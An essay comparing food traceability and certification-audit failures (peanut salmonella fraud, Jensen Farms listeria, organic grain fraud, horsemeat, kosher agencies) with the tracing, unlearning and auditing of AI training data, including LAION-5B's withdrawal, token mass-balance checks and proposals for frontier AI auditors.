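When an inspector finds a dangerous ingredient, someone has to trace where else it went. In 2005 British officials learned that a batch of chilli powder contained Sudan I, an illegal red dye that may cause cancer. A manufacturer had used the powder in Worcester sauce, and other companies had used the sauce in pies, soups and ready meals. Shops had to withdraw more than 400 products. Officials could find them because each company knew its suppliers and business customers, as EU law had just begun to require.

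Records of this kind can be slow to search. In 2018 American investigators spent weeks trying to trace lettuce contaminated with *E. coli*, often through handwritten records. Congress had told the FDA in 2011 to write stricter rules for high-risk foods, and the agency finished them in November 2022. Companies that handle foods such as leafy greens, soft cheese and shell eggs must give each lot a code and record it whenever they pack, ship, receive or transform the food. They must be able to send the FDA a sortable spreadsheet within 24 hours.

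Companies were supposed to comply by January 2026. In March 2025 the FDA announced a 30-month delay, because even firms that were ready could not get accurate codes from unprepared suppliers. Congress then barred enforcement before 20 July 2028. The rules will take effect more than 17 years after Congress asked for them.

Like chilli powder, a dataset can end up in many products. Books3 went into the Pile, and several developers trained models on the Pile. The EU's summaries let people trace part of that route, since developers have to name their largest public datasets. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that developers must update a summary every six months if they train the model further. For older models, though, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lets developers leave gaps if the information is unavailable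 or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. They must explain why, but they can cite their own poor records as the reason.

China's standard calls for tracing data one step back, by recording each item's source and time of collection. Neither system requires the publisher of a dataset to know who took a copy. The publisher of a free download may not know whom to contact, whereas a food company can telephone its customers.

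### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released its index of 5.85 billion images and captions in 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION took the index down within days.

Thiel selected pictures using LAION's own scores for how likely each was to be unsafe, rather than at random. Software compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so nobody had to look at the pictures. Child protection organisations then confirmed the matches. In August 2024 LAION issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after using lists from those organisations to remove 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million. China's hand check of 4,000 items would have had a 0.15% chance of including even one of them.

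People who had the old index could also use the reissue to remove the same links from their own copies, but nobody could make them do it. Models trained on the old index stayed in use too. Runway, which had helped to develop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, took its copy off a popular download site in August 2024, but other people's copies remained available. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, which is faster than any food recall. Once people have downloaded a model, it is hard to recall, like food already in their homes, and they can also make more copies of it.

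European law now also addresses what such models produce. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026. The ban applies regardless of what a system's training data contained.

### Deleting a model, or part of one

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and any models it had built with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms developed from children's data, and paid $1.5 million.

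This remedy takes away what the company gained, which a small fine does not. But the models in those cases were specialised and cost little to replace. Destroying a leading chatbot because of a few thousand documents would waste an enormous investment and cut off millions of users who had done nothing wrong. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy its pirated files but not its Claude models.

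Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a model forget selected data, called unlearning. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that data. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a version in 2021 that takes less computation. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one document, the developer retrains one model, which is a twentieth of the work. But removing 100 documents scattered at random will require retraining nearly all 20 models. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

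Most other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but the material is often still there. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2024 and found that the treated models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the team rounded off the models' numbers, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning one such model on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge its developers had tried to remove. Filtering the data before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did, held up far better against attempts to put the knowledge back.

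A regulator that ordered a developer to make a model unlearn a book would also struggle to confirm that the developer had complied. When a model has trained on a particular document, current tests detect this barely more often than guessing would, so a negative result after unlearning would prove very little. The regulator could check a full retraining more easily, by inspecting the new dataset and the records of the training run, provided the developer had kept track of where the book appeared in its data.

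## Audit and prosecution records: fraud in certification

Government inspectors reach few food plants, so private auditors do much of the checking. A supermarket or food manufacturer demands a certificate, and the supplier usually chooses and pays the firm that issues it. The table compares what private auditors concluded in four cases with what came out later.

| Case | Private verdict | What had happened | Who found out | Heaviest sentence |
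|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America, 2008–09 | "Superior" | Salmonella; 714 known illnesses and nine deaths | Health and agriculture officials | 28 years in prison |
| Jensen Farms cantaloupes, 2011 | "Superior" | Listeria; at least 33 deaths | Health officials | Five years' probation |
| Randy Constant's grain, 2010–17 | Certified organic | More than 10 million bushels falsely sold as organic | Competitors | Ten years and two months in prison |
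| Horsemeat in Europe, 2013 | Plants certified for hygiene and safety | Traders sold horse as beef | Ireland's food safety agency | Four and a half years in prison |

These cases show several ways an audit can go wrong, but they can't show how often audits fail, because an audit that stops a dirty plant from shipping leaves no court record.

### The peanut plant

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut paste in Blakely, Georgia, for Kellogg and other companies. In March 2008 it paid AIB, originally the American Institute of Baking, to audit the plant. The Tech's *Food Safety Problems Slip By Private Auditors* (2009), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that the company knew the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to do the audit. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. According to Supermarket News, he checked that the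 company had a programme for detecting contamination but did not ask for its results. AIB gave the plant 910 points out of 1,000 and later maintained that its auditor had done nothing wrong.

A month later a second firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, did ask for the results, but the company showed it no positive ones. The firm gave the plant 91 out of 100, which Food Engineering reports as an "excellent" rating. One of the firm's executives later said this score was in the bottom quarter of its audits that year, which a customer could not have known from the score alone.

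The company was also sending out false certificates. Kellogg wanted each lot of paste to come with a laboratory result showing that it was free of bacteria. In *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how the plant got round this:

1. It took a sample from the lot it was making and labelled the sample with the number of a future lot.
2. The laboratory tested the sample and reported the result under that number.
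3. The plant attached the result to the later lot, which nobody had tested.
4. If a result came back positive for a lot that had already gone out, the plant did not tell Kellogg.

In time the plant labeled samples from a single lot with the numbers of several future lots, which saved on testing. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60% of the lots for Kellogg were not tested for bacteria. Laboratory staff would have told a customer who called that the result was genuine. Comparing the test date with the production date could have exposed the trick. An AI developer could similarly show an auditor one dataset and train on another.

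The company's president, Stewart Parnell, also had staff retest contaminated lots until a test came back negative. If a test detects salmonella in 70% of samples from a contaminated lot, a single test would wrongly clear 30% of such lots. Allowing up to three tests would wrongly clear 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

The fraud came to light only after people fell ill and Minnesota's agriculture department found the outbreak strain in an open jar of peanut butter. The FDA had to invoke a law against bioterrorism to get the company's positive test results. Kellogg recalled more than seven million cases of food, at a cost of at least $65 million. Parnell received 28 years in prison, his brother Michael 20 and the plant's quality manager five, according to the Justice Department's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals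 ends with the Parnell brothers* (2025) reports that the brothers lost another appeal in 2025.

Nestlé sent its own auditors to Peanut Corporation of America's Georgia plant in 2002 and its Texas plant in 2006. They found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for dealing with salmonella (CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009)). Nestlé refused to buy from the company. Conditions may have changed by 2008, but Nestlé's auditors worked for the buyer, which would suffer if they missed something.

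### Cantaloupes and horsemeat

Jensen Farms in Colorado hired Primus Labs from a large retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditing firms, and Primus Labs passed the job to a subcontractor. The subcontractor's auditor spent about four hours at the farm in July 2011. He noted on the front page of the audit that the water used to wash the melons contained no disinfectant, a mistake that proved fatal, but still gave the farm a score of 96%.

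The FDA recommended a disinfectant but did not require one, and auditors deducted points only when a farm broke regulations. The subcontractor's president explained that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). The farm's owners, Eric and Ryan Jensen, told the committee's staff that he had advised them in 2010 to consider replacing their old cooling machine, which used chlorinated water. He did not remember giving any advice. The Jensens bought equipment designed for potatoes and never used its chlorine spray.

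The cantaloupe farmers Eric and Ryan Jensen were prosecuted even though nobody had lied to a customer. Health officials in Colorado learned that several listeria patients had eaten cantaloupe, and the FDA then found the bacteria in 13 of 39 samples from the Jensens' packing shed. The Jensens pleaded guilty to shipping adulterated food, a misdemeanour that requires no proof of intent (Justice Department, *Eric And Ryan Jensen Plead Guilty To All Counts*). They received probation and six months of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *No jail for 2 cantaloupe farmers guilty in deadly listeria outbreak*, 2014).

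Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.7% of those in 2010 ended in a pass. With so few failures, a pass was weak evidence that a farm was safe. If 5% of farms were dangerous and every farm that failed was among them, almost 4% of the farms that passed (3.7 ÷ 98.7) would still have been dangerous.

In the horsemeat case, auditors were not looking for the fraud. British and Irish retailers generally required meat processors to hold a private certificate, which the processors paid for. The audits covered hygiene, safety and paperwork, and the paperwork described the meat as beef. In January 2013 the Food Safety Authority of Ireland announced that DNA tests had found horse in 10 of 27 burger products. Most contained only traces, but horse made up 29% of the meat in one Tesco burger. Cruse writes that horse made up nearly a third of the hamburger supply, apparently a misreading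 of that figure. When EU governments tested more than 4,000 beef products that spring, fewer than 5% contained horse DNA.

In the 2013 European horsemeat scandal, some of the meat left Romanian slaughterhouses correctly labelled as horse, and traders further along the chain relabelled it as beef. A London court jailed one meat trader for four and a half years in 2017, and a Paris court sentenced a Dutch trader to two years in 2019. A British government inquiry led by the food scientist Chris Elliott recommended unannounced audits that check for fraud as well as poor hygiene.

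### Constant's grain

Organic corn looks and tastes like ordinary corn but can sell for about twice as much. Randy Constant, a Missouri businessman, co-founded a company in 2001 that managed organic fields in several states. The company paid a private certifier, Quality Assurance International, which inspected the farms about once a year by appointment. Chris Barnier, who kept the company's records and later worked as an inspector, thought it a "huge flaw" that farmers pay their certifiers. As an inspector, he found that staying longer than a couple of hours could feel like a provocation. *The Great Organic-Food Fraud*, Ian Parker's account of the case for The New Yorker, carried by Farming Portal, reports that a farmer working with Constant once sprayed a field but left its edges weedy so that it would look organic from the road.

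Buyers who ran their own tests did better. In 2001 the Clarkson Grain Company tested soybeans from Constant's company and found that they were genetically modified, which organic rules prohibit. It turned the trucks away for about a week, until they stopped coming. An employee guessed that Constant had found a buyer who did not test.

A trade magazine reported suspicions in 2007, but an investigation in Nevada came to nothing, according to *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report* (Roseboro, 2021). The case that eventually reached court began when competitors told federal investigators that Constant's prices were too low for organic grain (The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019)). Constant admitted to selling at least $142 million of grain from 2010 to 2017, and more than 90% of it was not organic, according to the Justice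 Department's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). The Organic Trade Association, an industry group, accuses Parker of neglecting facts for the sake of a good story but does not dispute the fraud.

### Why auditors go easy

An auditor who gives a client a failing report may lose that client to a more lenient firm. The deterrence rule therefore applies to auditors as well as sellers. For an auditor, *g* is the business the auditor would lose by writing a strict report, *p* is the chance that somebody rechecks the work, and *F* is the damage if the report turns out to be wrong. Hardly anyone rechecked food audits unless there was an outbreak, so *p* was tiny.

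Many buyers didn't press for better audits either. The Tech reports that many companies chose the cheapest audits, which cost as little as $1,000, while the FDA spent about $8,000 to inspect a plant. An official at the SQF Institute, which oversees one of the industry's auditing standards, told Supermarket News that firms know falsifying findings would jeopardise their accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation raises *F* but has little effect on *p*.

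The best experiment on this problem concerns pollution, not food. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In 2009 and 2010 Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

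1. They assigned auditors to factories at random, so that factories could not shop around.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They had engineers repeat a random fifth of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors invented them. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a dirty factory as clean. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better people. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation,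 and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also relied on engineers being able to measure the same chimney again and on the regulator being able to punish a factory that failed. Both conditions may be missing for training data. A second auditor could repeat a search of a dataset only if the developer had kept the dataset unchanged.

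### A private system that earned trust

Kosher certification shows that a private system can work even when the companies being certified pay for it. The law professor Timothy Lytton tells its history in *Kosher* (2013). In the early twentieth century the American kosher meat trade was notorious for fraud, racketeering and murder, and inspectors often depended on the slaughterhouses and butchers they supervised. Independent agencies later took over the work, trained inspectors and paid them directly.

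Lytton gives several reasons for the agencies' success. They compete on reliability, because an agency's symbol is worthless to a manufacturer if observant Jews don't trust it. They also depend on one another. A biscuit can be kosher only if its oil and flavourings are, and other agencies may have certified those. Each agency therefore has a reason to watch the rest. Observant customers care intensely and quickly spread news of a mistake. A large agency also has so many clients that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

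Lytton's evidence is mainly historical. Nobody has compared kosher certificates with random checks, as Duflo and colleagues did with smoke readings, so the system's error rate is unknown. His explanation may also be hard to apply to AI, because kosher customers both care about the rules and buy the food, while the writers and artists who care most about training data are usually not the customers who pay for the model.

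### Sales that exceed the harvest

Constant's fraud was large enough for arithmetic to reveal it. A mass-balance check compares what a business sells with what it could have produced:

certified sales ≤ certified acres × highest plausible yield + certified grain bought or in stock

In 2016 Constant's sales of organic corn implied a harvest of about 1,300 bushels an acre, when the land could plausibly have produced only about 130.

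A buyer could not easily make this calculation because a certificate covered a farm for a year, however much grain was sold under it, and did not have to state the farm's acreage. Around 2006, a grain trader named Duane Bushman telephoned Constant's business partner, who said that the company's Missouri farms grew about 1,500 acres of corn. Bushman realized that he had been buying far more corn than those farms could have produced.

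The Real Organic Project's *The Great Organic Food Fraud* suggests printing the acreage on certificates. This would have helped Bushman, but a more careful fraudster could sell a plausible amount to each of ten buyers. To catch that, somebody has to add up all the sales. Certifiers are in the best position to do so because, according to Penn State Extension's *Protecting Organic Crop Integrity*, they already review a farm's yields and sales. However, they start from records the farmer provides. Since 2024, federal rules have required certifiers to include a mass-balance check in annual inspections.

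Mass-balance checks also work for whole countries. Cruse notes that Malaysia exported more honey than it could produce, because traders were relabelling Chinese honey there to avoid American tariffs. But these checks cannot detect a farmer who sprays a certified field and sells only that field's crop.

### Counting tokens

The same check could expose some false claims about licensed data. The following developer and all its figures are invented. The developer advertises a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text, and an auditor adds up the text that its records cover:

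| Source | Distinct tokens | Times used | Tokens accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed news | 0.3 trillion | 2 | 0.6 trillion |
| Licensed books | 0.1 trillion | 4 | 0.4 trillion |
| Openly licensed code | 0.6 trillion | 2 | 1.2 trillion |
| Public-domain text | 0.4 trillion | 2 | 0.8 trillion |
| Total | 1.4 trillion | | 3.0 trillion |

The auditor then needs a figure for the total that does not depend on the developer's list of sources. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter the model uses to process it:

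operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the data centre's logs show 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the developer used about six trillion tokens. The licences and public-domain sources account for only half of these, so the rest must have come from somewhere else.

Unlike grain, text can be used more than once. The developer could reply that it had used everything about twice as often as the table states, or that another model had written the missing half. The auditor would need the training logs and the synthetic data to test either answer. Small thefts would also go unnoticed. The pirated Books3 collection, at roughly 17 billion tokens, would make up 0.3% of the total if the developer had used it once.

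In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of falsely claiming to have trained its software on millions of faces. IntelliVision had used pictures of about 100,000 people, plus variants generated from those pictures. The company settled without a fine.

### Certificates for data and for procedures

Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in January 2024 by the former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models trained without unlicensed copyrighted work. All the training data must be supplied by its owner under a contract for training, openly licensed, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. The developer must also have a process for checking rights and keep records of the data it used. Bria AI, the image company that scored well in the Dublin audit, was among the first to receive the certificate.

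Fairly Trained's standard is clear, much like a standard of identity, and is useful to buyers. But applicants pay for the certificate, and Fairly Trained judges them mainly on their written answers. It can withdraw a certificate over a false answer, but only if someone discovers that the answer was false. A developer with much to hide could also choose not to apply, so the certificate is mainly useful for recognising careful companies.

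ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for a company's procedures, such as assigning responsibility for AI, assessing risks and recording where its data came from. An outside auditor checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model or dataset. AIB similarly confirmed that the peanut plant had a testing programme without looking at the results.

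Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received the certificate. Later that year it agreed to destroy its pirated book files as part of the copyright settlement. The certificate made no claim about the legality of individual files, so it wasn't false, but a customer who took it as a sign of clean data would have been wrong.

### When the supplier is wrong

A careful developer can also be misled by its suppliers, as livestock farmers were when they bought Constant's grain. The chickens and cattle that ate it no longer qualified as organic, but thousands of people paid extra for the meat.

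Workers who produce training examples can pass off a machine's work as their own. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical papers. They estimated from the texts and keystrokes that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small, and the rate may be lower for other tasks because summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported, from leaked documents, that unqualified contractors had submitted large amounts of low-quality work to a project that Scale AI, a large data supplier, was running for Google. Scale AI disputed the story.

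An honest supplier can also pass on a problem. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly had come from other AI image generators, including Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, which accepted AI-generated images if they were labelled. Adobe had permission from those contributors, but the artists whose work Midjourney had used had not given any. A certificate based only on Adobe's contracts would not have revealed this, whereas a kosher agency would have asked what the ingredients were themselves made from.

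### Auditors for AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose private auditors with access to a developer's confidential information. They argue that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains do, although the peanut and cantaloupe cases show that food is a modest standard. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors have more access and take less on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

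This scale addresses the problem with the second peanut audit, where the auditor asked the right question and the company left out the bad results. The proposal also addresses several of the incentives that Duflo and colleagues studied. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

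Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from the business, though the companies still pay for their own audits. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure still suggests that auditors' work needs to be rechecked permanently.

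Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or promote auditing, and could benefit from it. It also covers less than many critics of training data would want, since it is limited to the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security and social harms such as addiction. An auditor checking for misuse might examine whether a developer had filtered out dangerous biology, but would have no particular reason to look for pirated novels. If the audit standards did not cover training data, an auditor who found pirated novels anyway could note the problem on the front page and still give the company a high mark, as the auditor at Jensen Farms did.
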